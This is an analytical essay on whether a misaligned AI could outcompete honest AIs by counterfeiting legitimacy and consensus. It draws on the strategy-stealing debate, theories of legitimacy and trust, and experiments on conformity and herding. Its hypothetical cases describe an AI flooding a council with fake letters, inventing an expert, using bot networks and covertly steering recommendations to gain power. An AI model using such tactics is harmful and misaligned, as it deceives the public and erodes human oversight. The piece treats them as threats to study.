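# Counterfeit legitimacy and manufactured consensus: can a deceptive AI gain influence that an honest AI cannot match?

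## Why an honest majority is expected to keep its influence

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of the worry behind it is that a capable AI with some other goal could gather money, computing power, allies and public support to pursue it, which could leave people with less say over their own future. Such an AI could buy some of what it needs. Trust, a good reputation and public support mostly can't be bought, but people have long faked them with invented supporters, invented experts and borrowed identities.

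There is a serious argument that honest AIs can match the influence of an AI willing to fake legitimacy and consensus, at least if the honest side starts with most of the resources. The simplest reason to doubt this is that a deceptive AI can do everything an honest one can, and more. Most of the later debate is about where the argument fails.

### The symmetry argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) argues that humans can expect to keep their share of influence by copying an unaligned AI's strategy. Suppose the AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the AI is better than humans at turning resources into more resources, its share could grow until it holds nearly everything. But the humans can divide into 99 groups, each with about as many resources as the AI, and each group can do what the AI does.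 The world then contains 100 parties of about equal size using the same strategy, and none has reason to expect more than the others. The AI may still get lucky, and some human groups will do badly, but on average humans end up with 99% of the influence.

The idea goes back to Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In her model, players divide a fixed pot. Each player picks an action and then receives a non-negative share of the pot, and the shares add up to one. The shares can also depend on a fact about the world that the players do not know. The game is symmetric, which means that if two players swapped actions, they would swap shares.

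Her second theorem concerns a coalition that contains at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1. For any strategy the other players use, such a coalition has a strategy that earns it at least (k−1)/k of the pot on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's case. The proof divides the majority into k−1 groups of the rival's size. The rival may choose its actions at random, so each group independently draws its actions from the same probabilities the rival uses. The rules treat these groups and the rival alike, so all k groups, including the rival, have the same expected share. Those shares cannot add up to more than one, so the rival gets at most 1/k on average.

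The majority can do this without a good guess about the unknown fact, because it copies a strategy. It also does not need to be better organised than its rival, because the groups never have to confer with one another. Taylor raises this second point because a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, and a plan that relied on a secret shared by the whole majority would be fragile.

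The guarantee weakens as the honest majority gets thinner. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out symmetric games in which a coalition with just under two-thirds of the players cannot secure more than half of the pot. An honest minority gets no useful guarantee. In the game from Taylor's first theorem, the players who chose the most popular action split the whole pot, so a majority that picks one action at random and plays it in unison will take nearly all of it if there are enough actions to choose from.

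The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a game theory argument that in certain symmetric games the second player cannot have a sure way to win, because the first player could have used it instead. The rules of Taylor's model always allow copying, but in the real world this has to be assumed. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

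### Why copying works for money

Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for. Money is the clearest example, and computing power is another. Christiano specifies flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so a plan that served only one fixed aim would be of little use to them.

An AI whose only aim is to fill the universe with paperclips (the stock example in this literature of a goal nobody shares) would first have to become rich, so it might found a profitable company. Humans with an aligned AI can found the same sort of company, and in Christiano's words "the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". The two differ only when they spend the money, and humans neither want nor need to copy the spending on paperclips. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an essay on Christiano's assumption, notes that if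 an AI holds 10% of all power and uses it up on paperclips, humanity loses only that 10%. The dangerous strategies are the ones that increase the AI's share of power, and those tend to be useful whatever one's goals are.

The same essay illustrates the argument with investment funds. Imagine a fund with $1 million that blunders and permanently loses $100,000 to a competitor. Its manager worries that the competitor will grow faster and eventually own almost everything. The worry is reasonable, because if two sides start with $50 each, and one triples its money every year while the other doubles it, the slower side holds about 12% of the total after five years and under 2% after ten. The manager's remedy is to split the remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000 and have each of them invest as the competitor does. All ten funds then have about the same expected return, so the original owner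 keeps about 90% of the money and the initial loss does not compound.

Copying can fail even here, because the competitor may keep its methods secret or rely on machine-learning engineers whom the manager does not have. Taylor adds that what a player should do to gain resources usually depends on its circumstances. A player would therefore have to copy a way of turning its own circumstances into resources, and she says it is not obvious how to infer this from someone else's behaviour.

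This difficulty is small for money, since any $100,000 is worth the same as any other, but large for influence that depends on a particular history.

### Influence that money does not buy

Suppose two people want to convince a town that its water is safe. One has ten million pounds. The other is a doctor who has treated the townspeople for twenty years and has several times told them unwelcome things that proved right. The rich man can put an advertisement on every bus and hire an excellent chemist, but he can't buy the trust the doctor has earned, because it comes from what has already happened between the doctor and the townspeople. He could pay the doctor to speak for him, but the townspeople would trust the doctor's word much less once they heard about the payment.

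Some influence is non-fungible, meaning that general-purpose resources cannot simply be exchanged for it. Examples include earned trust, reputation and recognised authority. The distinction is not sharp, because someone who buys an old newspaper gets some of its readers' trust, at least until they notice a change, and someone with money and patience can fund a good clinic and wait for it to earn trust. Christiano gives the example of a parliament whose obscure rules allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values, with no equivalent for people who hold other values. He suggests that the losing groups would need to keep the option of setting up a different parliament, but he is unsure that even this would be enough.

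The argument that a majority keeps its share of influence holds less strictly when one kind of influence can't be exchanged for another. A side with 99% of the money does not necessarily have 99% of the trust, and its 99 groups cannot convert one into the other on demand. On its own this need not hurt the honest side, because humans and their institutions start with nearly all the trust, such as a patient's trust in a family doctor of twenty years. But someone who impersonates that doctor, or fabricates a few thousand neighbours who all seem to agree, can for a while have some of the influence that the real doctor and real neighbours would have had.

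### A misaligned AI and an honest one

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. Christiano's "unaligned" means much the same. An honest AI does not lie, create false impressions by other means, or pretend to be a human or another party. Honesty concerns an AI's means and alignment concerns its ends, so an AI can have one without the other. A fully aligned system by definition pursues human goals, according to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), and some humans have goals that call for lying. A misaligned system may tell the truth most of the time because the truth usually serves it well enough. The contest here is between a misaligned AI that deceives whenever deception helps and an honest AI that works for people.

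Suppose a town council must decide whether to hand its road repairs and bus timetables to an AI system. An honest AI that favours the proposal can campaign quite hard for it. It can publish its case under its own name, state who operates it and what they stand to gain, and answer residents' questions, including what happens when the system fails. If three hundred residents sign its petition, it submits their names without adding fake ones.

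A misaligned AI might back the same proposal because it wants a foothold in the town's systems for purposes it keeps secret. It also finds three hundred willing residents, but the council receives four thousand letters, most of them from people who do not exist, and a thoughtful endorsement from a retired traffic engineer whose career is made up. The honest AI could have made every argument the councillors see, but the fabrications mislead them about who supports the proposal and how many.

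An AI that did this might believe it was doing good. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a set of imagined situations, each with a misaligned choice and an aligned one. In one of them, an AI has significant influence over what content people are recommended. The misaligned choice is to subtly shift the recommendations so that the public grows more favourable to AI, in the belief that this will be good for everyone in the long run. The aligned choice is to run the system for its stated purpose and leave AI policy to democratic processes. This is stricter than honesty alone requires, since an honest AI may still argue openly for a policy.

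### How far Christiano trusts the assumption

Christiano writes that the assumption "isn't really true", but that it is close enough to the truth for people to act as if it held and then study the ways it might fail. When Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his work, objected in the comments that it looked more like a goal than a proposition, Christiano replied that he had meant it as something to assume for the sake of argument, for instance to show that a given way of building AI would turn out all right. He agreed that the goal of making it true deserved a better name.

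Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may learn to build very capable AI without learning to align it, which would leave them without an aligned AI to copy an unaligned one's strategy. Several others involve threats and bargaining, or the fact that humans need a living planet and machines may not. Two bear directly on faked support. People may be easier to persuade of some things than of others, and an agent that does not care how it acquires influence might gain more than people who do. Christiano also notes that a majority does not need to copy a minority that it can stop.

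Another objection to the argument does not involve lying. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a formal model in which AIs grow in proportion to the resources they keep. In the model, aligned AIs give humans resources that misaligned AIs would keep, so a single insufficiently aligned AI with resources is enough to reduce the human share to a baseline level or below.

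Deception raises a different problem from the ones the fund manager faced, because an honest AI would have the knowledge and the means to write four thousand false letters but would refuse. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario from January 2026, describes this problem on a world scale. Two misaligned AIs use tens of thousands of disguised online bots to turn countries against the United States, which relies on an honest AI. A footnote explains that the two have a significant advantage in "information warfare", despite having fewer resources, because law, honesty and human endorsement do not constrain them. That advantage is an assumption of the story, so the story illustrates the claim but is not evidence for it.

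If an AI is willing to counterfeit trust and public support, does it gain a lasting share of influence that an honest majority cannot match, even with far more of everything money can buy? The answer depends on what fake crowds and fake people achieve in practice, how much an honest AI gives up by not using them, and how long the gains last once others start looking for fakes, all of which can be investigated.

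## What makes legitimacy or consensus counterfeit

The four thousand letters to the town council faked public support, which matters to a council because it bears on whether going ahead would be right. To say exactly what such letters fake, we need to know what genuine legitimacy is, and "legitimacy" has two meanings, one of which can apply without the other in a case like this.

### Accepted as rightful, and rightful

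In the descriptive sense, legitimacy depends on what people believe. The German sociologist Max Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people living under it have a certain faith in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he traced that faith to long tradition, devotion to a particular ruler, or confidence in the law. He thought this faith worth studying because people uphold an order they believe in more steadily than one they follow out of habit or self-interest.

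Most research on organisations now follows the sociologist Mark Suchman, who in 1995 defined legitimacy as a general belief, which people may hold without thinking about it, that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by a society's norms and values. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a chapter Suchman co-wrote, drops "desirable" because it invites confusion with status and reputation, and settles on "perceived appropriateness". A tax office can be legitimate in this sense without anyone admiring it.

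Deephouse and colleagues also distinguish organisations that people have examined and found proper from those that people accept without examining them. Shoppers take a long-established food company for granted, while government inspectors keep checking it. The shoppers' acceptance is more secure because they don't plan to re-examine the company. The organisation theorists John Meyer and Brian Rowan wrote in 1977 that legitimacy protects an organisation from having its conduct questioned. A misaligned AI with purposes to hide would value that protection highly.

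In its normative sense, legitimacy means that power meets some standard that makes it acceptable, whatever people think of it. Many philosophers distinguish an authority that is merely effective, because enough people go along with its claim to rule, from one that has the right it claims. They disagree about the standard. John Locke thought it was consent. Joseph Raz argued that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement.

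The difference between the two senses is easiest to see with law. In *Legitimacy in the Literature*, Stephens, Azizzadeh and Au (2025) point out that speeding is illegal whether or not the police catch the driver. Similarly, a company can break a community's norms while the community believes that it complies. They reviewed research on companies' carbon cuts and found that most of it studies how the cuts look to others.

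People can also accept an undeserving institution through an honest mistake, so a gap between appearance and fact does not prove that anyone has faked anything. Finding such a gap does not require a full moral theory. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's own beliefs, which is different from people believing that it is legitimate. Suppose the townspeople think that the council should hand over the buses only if most residents want it to. If most do not, the handover fails by the town's own standard, however many people the letters have convinced. *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) similarly argues that a factual description of how people stand towards power can yield a verdict on its legitimacy without relying on moral commitments.

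People judge legitimacy partly by what they think others accept. *Legitimacy as a social process* attributes to Weber the view that an order seems valid to individuals when they perceive that others support it, and that they then comply even if they privately disagree. Someone who can fake that support can therefore get some of the compliance without changing anyone's mind about the order.

### Why people have to go by signs

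Trust has the same two-sided structure. In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), the political scientist Russell Hardin argued that to trust someone is to believe they have reason to take your interests into account, often because they want the relationship to continue. Trust is then a belief about another person, whereas trustworthiness is a fact about that person. The philosopher Onora O'Neill concluded from this difference that it makes little sense to want more trust in general, because trust is only useful when people place it in those who deserve it. She also argued, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, that deception damages trust more than secrecy does.

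Nobody can directly see trustworthiness, sincerity or how many residents want a new bus timetable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* observes that people need far more information than they can gather and check for themselves. So they rely on visible signs, such as a signature, a uniform, a long record or a full hall. These signs are useful because they usually accompany what people can't see.

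*Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (Fearon, 2013) sets out the sociologist Diego Gambetta's account of mimicry. A "mimic" lacks a property that a "dupe" cannot observe, and he chooses signals in the hope that the dupe will believe he has it. One of Fearon's examples is a minor with a fake driving licence. Another is a Tutsi who tried to pass as a Hutu during the Rwandan genocide, which shows that mimicry is not always wrong.

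Why doesn't the dupe just check? Fearon's model gives a precise answer. Let checking cost *d*, let a missed mimic cost *l*, and let *p* be the chance that a mimic slips through even when someone checks. Checking then pays only if the share of mimics among those showing the sign is above

*d* / (*l* × (1 − *p*)).

Suppose that verifying a letter takes £2 worth of a council clerk's time, that a fake letter that gets through does £50 worth of harm, and that verification catches four fakes in five. Verification is then worthwhile only if more than 2 / (50 × 0.8), or 5%, of letters are fake. A clerk who thinks the share is lower can sensibly accept letters without checking them. People who accept signs of legitimacy or consensus unchecked are therefore not necessarily gullible, though fakers can exploit their policy.

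### A definition

Gambetta's mimic is close to what "counterfeit" needs to mean for legitimacy and consensus. A counterfeit exists when:

- people reasonably read some sign as evidence of a property;
- someone produces the sign although the property is absent;
- that person intends others to infer the property anyway.

The word "reasonably" excludes private superstitions. If a councillor believes that only honest people send handwritten envelopes, a liar who happens to write by hand has not counterfeited honesty. The requirement of intention excludes accidents, such as a faulty web form that files each petition signature twice, though the clerk would still need to correct the count.

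Letters of support can be counterfeit even when they match public opinion. Suppose that most of the town favours the AI system, and its backer still sends four thousand invented letters. A letter is evidence that a particular resident cared enough to write, but no such residents exist. Tim Worstall, in a comment on Schliesser's *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), distinguished coins made of base metal from coins of good metal struck outside the king's mint. The second sort did not cheat the shopkeeper, but it did cheat the king of his cut. Invented letters that match real opinion are a little like the second sort, since they take from residents the choice of whether to speak.

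Four common counterfeits fit the definition, and each fakes something different.

| Counterfeit | What people see | What they infer | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astroturfing | A movement that seems to have sprung up by itself | People reached the same view separately | Independence |
| Sockpuppets | Many accounts that agree | Many people hold the view | Number |
| Impersonation | A known name, face or letterhead | That person or institution is speaking | Identity |
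| Invented endorsement | Approval from an expert or a customer | Someone competent looked and approved | Judgement |

A company could astroturf by having real employees each write once under their own names. The number of supporters and their identities would be accurate, and only their apparent independence would be false. Campaigns often combine several kinds of deception. For example, the letter to the council from the made-up traffic engineer presented an expert judgement that no expert had made, and it also inflated the number of supporters by one.

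Meta bans "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which it defines as the use of several accounts or other assets working together, with fake accounts central to the operation. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) studied Twitter accounts that behaved with suspicious similarity during the 2019 British general election. They called the behaviour coordinated, but did not call it inauthentic because the data could not establish whether the accounts were authentic. They note that people also behave alike without any plan, as when a joke or a hashtag spreads. Similar behaviour is a reason to look more closely, but on its own it does not show that independence was faked.

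### Persuasion that fakes no support

Open advertising does not meet the definition, because nobody mistakes a company's poster for the view of their neighbours. Neither does lobbying by someone who names his client, because councillors can discount what he tells them by as much as they think the client's interest warrants.

Propaganda published under its author's own name can be dishonest without being this kind of counterfeit. When a government radio station lies about the harvest, its listeners still know that the government runs it. A sockpuppet account, by contrast, can make only true, well-put arguments and still mislead people about how many others find them convincing.

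Support that somebody has organised or paid for is harder to classify. When a trade union hires coaches and prints placards for a march, its members still choose to come, and onlookers can tell from a thousand identical placards that the march was organised. Organised support is counterfeit only when the organiser hides the organisation to make the marchers look unconnected.

When people are paid to attend a rally, their attendance doesn't show that they support the cause. Some may agree with it, but they would have come for the money anyway. If the public knows about the payment, the rally is a kind of advertisement, but if the organiser conceals it, onlookers infer that people came because they cared.

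### Harder cases

Suppose a campaign group collects real signatures for a form letter to councillors about buses, and most of the signatories never read it. The letters accurately show who signed and how many people did, but they may mislead councillors about the signatories' judgement. Whether they do depends on how councillors reasonably read a form letter. If councillors have seen hundreds and take each one to mean "this person was willing to sign something about buses", the letters give them no false impression. But if the group uses software to reword every letter so that each seems to be written by the resident who signed it, councillors will infer more thought than the residents gave the matter, and the letters are counterfeit.

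When an AI drafts a letter for someone who reads it and agrees with it, the support is real, even though the letter may look like a fabricated one. People have long signed what secretaries and speechwriters wrote for them. But the letter can still give a false impression of effort. A careful two-page letter used to show that somebody had spent an evening on it, and councillors may have treated that time as a measure of how much the writer cared. While they still read letters that way, a resident who uses AI to seem to have spent the evening is faking something small. Once everyone knows that drafting takes a minute, councillors can no longer reasonably infer effort from a careful letter, so there is nothing to fake. Whether a sign can be counterfeited therefore changes as people learn how much effort it takes to produce.

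Writing under a pseudonym does not necessarily make support counterfeit. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the Federalist Papers, 85 essays in favour of the proposed United States Constitution, under the single name "Publius". Readers could tell that this was a pen name, so it did not mislead them about who was writing, and sharing one name made the support look smaller than it was. Signing the essays as 85 different citizens would have been sockpuppetry, because it would have made three supporters look like 85.

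In the first essay, though, Hamilton tells his readers that he has considered the Constitution attentively and favours it, but not that he had been a delegate to the convention that drafted it and had signed the result. A reader could well have taken him for a bystander. On that narrow point, he arguably let his pen name make him seem independent when he wasn't.

Suppose that ten thousand copies of one AI system write to the council in favour of a proposal. Each letter is clearly labelled as written by an AI and names the system. Each copy has weighed the proposal and, in whatever sense an AI can be sincere, means what it writes. Nobody has lied, and if nobody intends the council to count the letters as separate opinions, the definition is not met. The council can still go badly wrong. Agreement among ten thousand residents who had thought about the question separately would be good evidence,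 because their individual errors would tend to cancel out. Copies of one system share its training and therefore most of its errors, so if the system has misunderstood the bus contract, probably nearly all the copies have too, and the council learns little more from their letters than it would from one.

Different AI systems that talk to one another may have a milder form of the same problem, since some studies that Di Marco and colleagues survey suggest that interacting AI agents can spontaneously develop shared conventions and biases. A rule against lying would not protect the council from either mistake, so the council would also need to count the copies as roughly one voice.

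### Whether deceived people have consented

An AI system that gains acceptance through counterfeit support has authority in the descriptive sense, at least until people find out, because that sense requires only that people believe it has authority. The normative claim is that consent obtained by deception does not authorise. A householder who lets in a man wearing a gas company's uniform has agreed to admit a gas inspector. If he is a burglar, her invitation gives him no right to be there, because she never agreed to admit a burglar.

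Locke's theory can accommodate the same idea. He holds that people already have authority over themselves and transfer it to a government through the social contract, so a government's legitimacy depends on whether the transfer happened in the right way. It is hard to see how people can transfer that authority through a decision that someone else has arranged for them to make in ignorance.

False letters are a less direct deception than a false uniform. The councillors know they are handing the buses to an AI system and are mistaken only about how many residents want this. But a council acts on residents' behalf, so residents' support is part of what entitles the council to agree. A misaligned AI also deceives the councillors in a way that resembles the burglar's deception, because it hides its purposes for wanting the buses.

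Not every deception cancels consent. If it did, hardly any elected government would have authority, since politicians mislead voters in every election. Contract law in many countries lets a person cancel an agreement if the other side's false statement induced her to make it, and also lets her keep the agreement once she knows the truth. Something like this seems right for political consent. A deception counts when it comes from the party that gains power and people would have decided differently without it, but they can still ratify their decision after learning the truth. Locke's account allows for this, since he applied consent to a government's continuing performance as well as to its founding. A deceiver therefore does a second wrong if it uses its power to make itself hard to remove, because people then lose the chance to reconsider.

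None of this settles the matter for those who do not ground authority in consent. Thomas Hobbes thought that a promise to obey a threatening conqueror creates a sovereign as legitimate as any other, and he might not have objected much to false letters. On Raz's view, an AI that won its position by fraud could in principle be a legitimate authority over bus timetables if people did better by following it. But the townspeople would have to find out whether they did, and a system that deceived them to get the job is a poor source of information about its own performance.

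### Dennett on counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, the philosopher Daniel Dennett applied the word "counterfeit" to people. He wrote that societies have always punished the forging of money severely because it undermines the trust they depend on, and that AI now lets anyone make fake people who pass for real ones online. He called these fake people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

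Dennett explained why counterfeit people work with an idea from his earlier philosophy, the intentional stance, which people adopt when they predict a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. They do this with almost anything that talks sensibly, and he thought that even experts find it nearly impossible to resist. *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, reconstructs the rest of his argument. People can no longer assume they are dealing with a person, and the powerful companies that control the technology can exploit their readiness to trust it. Telling real people from fakes may become so tiring that many give up and turn passive, which harms democracy because it needs informed and active citizens. Dennett concluded that governments should outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along. Marcus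 (2026), in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, has since renewed the call for such a law in the United States.

Some readers thought Dennett could not call these systems counterfeit people, because his intentional stance holds that a system really has beliefs if treating it as a believer works well enough. But having beliefs does not make something a person, as commenters at Daily Nous replied in his defense. When an AI writes to a town council posing as a resident, the letter is false because it doesn't come from a human being who lives in the town and has one vote there, and that would be so even if the AI had a rich inner life.

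Eric Schliesser, a philosopher who had commented on a draft of the essay, raised a more serious objection in *Counterfeit digital persons*. Dennett wrote that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. Schliesser thinks this mistakes an ideal for a description of how democracies work. In a large society nobody can understand most of what the government does, and democracies get by because parties, newspapers, interest groups, academics and civil servants make up for what voters do not know. If voters were never well informed, fake people cannot destroy democracy by misinforming them.

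One reader answered in the comments that democracy may still need some minimum of informed consent, even though nobody is ever perfectly informed. A false crowd can also mislead the institutions on Schliesser's list, because they depend on the same visible signs as everyone else. A party looks at its mail, for example, and a reporter quotes residents who seem typical.

The institutions Schliesser discusses have staff who can check, and he adds that politicians still vote in person and that much of social life requires people to turn up. Another commenter pointed out that a counterfeit person who has argued online about a school board's plans cannot come to the board's meeting. A third replied that school boards moved their meetings to Zoom during the pandemic, and that some people wanted to keep the online option.

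## How a false crowd changes what people believe and do

A counterfeit resident can affect the council's meeting about the buses without attending it, because real residents take some of their beliefs from what others seem to believe. Many also keep quiet when they feel outnumbered, and many join a campaign only after others have. Psychologists, economists and sociologists described these habits long before software could generate a crowd.

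### Agreement as evidence

Suppose a resident has read that the AI system would make the buses cheaper to run. She knows little about buses and gives the claim a 30% chance of being true. Then a stranger tells her it is true. How much this should change her estimate depends on how often strangers endorse true claims and how often they endorse false ones. Suppose a stranger in this town endorses a claim of this kind with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The endorsement is then 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This number is called the likelihood ratio.

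To update her belief, she turns it into odds. A 30% chance is odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43, and each independent endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5.

| Independent endorsements | Odds | Belief that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.96 | 49% |
| 5 | 3.25 | 76% |
| 10 | 24.7 | 96% |

Each stranger is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss, but agreement among ten of them takes her from doubt to 96% confidence. That confidence is justified if they reached their views independently.

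Multiplying is valid only if, whether the claim is true or false, one stranger's view gives her no information about what the next will say. If one operator runs all ten accounts, the other nine endorsements would have followed the first whether or not the claim was true. Each of those nine has a likelihood ratio of 1, so she should multiply only once, which gives 39%. Even that is generous, because it assumes that the operator is as good and as disinterested a judge as an ordinary stranger. If the operator would have endorsed the claim in any case, the endorsements give her no evidence and she should stay at 30%.

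Her reasoning was sound, so better reasoning would not have protected her. She was wrong only about where the endorsements came from. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar mistake with a single chatbot, which is inclined to agree and picks examples that fit what the user already suspects. A user who takes these examples for a fair sample becomes more confident with each one but gets no closer to the truth.

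Real endorsements can also mislead someone who doesn't see how many people declined to give one. If a stranger declines to endorse a claim with probability 0.4 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, each refusal multiplies the odds that the claim is true by two-thirds and cancels one endorsement. Ten endorsements from twenty people are therefore no evidence either way. An honest campaign that submits three hundred genuine signatures also leaves out the residents who declined to sign, though a council can at least ask how many there were.

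### Going along and going quiet

People also go along with a crowd that has not convinced them. Psychologists call it informational influence when people treat others' opinions as evidence, and normative influence when they conform to fit in or avoid trouble.

The best-known demonstration is a series of experiments that the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. He seated a student in a group of seven to nine and asked each member to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. But all the other members of the group were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong answer. On average, the students went along with them in 37% of those rounds, although about a quarter never did.

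Asch's helpers were a false crowd, since they posed as separate participants and had agreed on their answers beforehand. He found that three helpers had nearly as much effect as a larger group. When one helper gave the right answer, the students' errors fell to about a quarter of their former level. An honest side facing a false crowd may therefore not need to match its numbers, because one visible dissenter may relieve much of the pressure.

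Someone has to be willing to dissent, however. In 1974 the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people fear isolation and keep watching which opinions are gaining ground. Those who think their own view is losing tend to keep it to themselves, which makes the view look weaker than it is and leads more of its supporters to fall silent. She called this a spiral of silence. She measured people's willingness to speak by asking whether they would want to join in if a stranger brought up a disputed subject on a five-hour train journey. The theory doesn't require the first impression to be accurate, so a false crowd could start the spiral.

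The average effect seems to be small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of about 0.1 between thinking that others share one's opinion and being willing to express it. Perceived support therefore accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in people's willingness to speak. The correlation was stronger when people were talking to family, friends or neighbours, whose opinion of them matters more. Small effects could build up if each person's silence makes others less willing to speak, but a correlation measured at one moment can't show whether that happens.

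Some people go beyond staying silent and publicly support what they privately oppose. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification and wrote a book about it, *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Many citizens had pretended to be loyal, and each had taken the others' apparent loyalty as a reason to keep pretending.

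This makes a false crowd harder to measure. Suppose the fake letters persuade two hundred real residents that opposing the AI system would make them unpopular, so they sign the petition for it. A clerk who checks every name will find two hundred real people, and removing the fake letters would not remove their signatures. But this support can collapse, as it did for Kuran's governments, because the signatories have not changed their minds and may say so as soon as it seems safe.

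### Thresholds for joining

Joining a march or a strike is riskier if few others do it. In *Threshold models of collective behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will.

In his example, 100 people stand in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join, and those two lead the person with threshold 2 to join. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

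Suppose the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead. The first person would still break a window, but nobody would join in, because nobody has a threshold of 1, and the riot would end with one rioter. An observer would probably conclude that the first crowd was violent and the second peaceful, although the only difference is a one-point change in one person's threshold. Granovetter concluded that we can't safely infer people's wishes from what a crowd does.

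A single false participant is enough to restore the riot. The two people with threshold 2 see the impostor and the first rioter and join, bringing the total to four. The person with threshold 3 then joins, and everyone else follows in turn. The impostor can then leave without ending the riot, because each real participant sees 99 others and nobody's threshold is higher than that.

Granovetter chose a crowd that was very sensitive to small changes, and most crowds are probably less so. If one person had a threshold of 0 and the other 99 all had a threshold of 50, then 48 false participants would bring in none of the 99, and 49 would bring in all of them. Someone faking a crowd usually doesn't know the thresholds, and real people rarely know exactly how many others have joined. So the model shows that a few impostors can have a very large effect, but not how often they will.

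### Download counts and a single false vote

Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested how much visible popularity changes what people choose. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), they built a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds". Each world showed how often its earlier visitors had downloaded each song.

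Popular songs were more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, among visitors who could see the counts than among visitors who chose alone. Different songs also became popular in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among independent listeners came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

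Those counts were genuine. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts falsified them by showing later visitors an inverted popularity ranking, in an experiment with 12,207 people in all. Most songs falsely presented as popular did become more popular. But the very best songs regained their position in the long run, and visitors downloaded fewer songs overall. If this carries over to politics, false support should most help proposals of middling merit that people find hard to judge. A town's choice of bus operator may well be of that kind, though the comparison is imperfect because listeners can sample a song in a few minutes and residents can't sample ten years of bus management.

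For *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor worked with a news website whose users vote comments up or down. Over five months, they gave a single false vote to a few thousand comments chosen at random from about 101,000 new ones. The first person to see a comment with a false upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than the first person to see an untouched comment. Comments with a false upvote also ended with scores 25% higher on average.

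False downvotes had no lasting effect, because later readers made up for them with extra upvotes. Readers apparently corrected undeserved downvotes but not undeserved upvotes, which would make faking support easier than faking opposition. The herding appeared for comments on politics and business, but not for those on economics or general news. A vote is also a very small commitment, so the experiment doesn't show that any reader changed their mind about the topic.

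### One person among several AIs

More recent experiments put a person in a conversation with several AI agents. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, recruited just over ninety people to discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. Every condition used the same prepared arguments, and multiple chatbots took turns presenting them, so a person with five chatbots heard more speakers but no more arguments. The chatbots agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other.

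When chatbots disagreed with people, those who faced three chatbots moved about half a point towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved slightly away from it. Five chatbots did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that people resisted because five chatbots all disagreeing with them felt like an attempt to push them around.

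The participants' own reports point to social pressure as the source of influence. One person in the single-chatbot group mentioned feeling pressure to agree, compared with four in the three-chatbot group and six in the five-chatbot group, and some said they had felt left out. But people facing several chatbots did not rate the information as more reliable. Song and colleagues suggest that people assume chatbots draw on the same system or data and therefore hear their agreement as repetition. The resident should treat agreement among ten accounts the same way if she knows they belong to one operator. Age may explain some of the rise in pressure, since the five-chatbot group was about seven years younger on average than the others, and its younger members tended to report more pressure.

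The effect of using more chatbots varies by setting. In *The More, the Stronger*, people who discussed two paintings with five AI agents shifted their opinions more than people who discussed them with one, perhaps because few of them had a view of the paintings that they wanted to defend. Earlier tests with robots also had mixed results. According to the survey in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one team repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity, another team found some, and in a third study children conformed while adults tended to resist.

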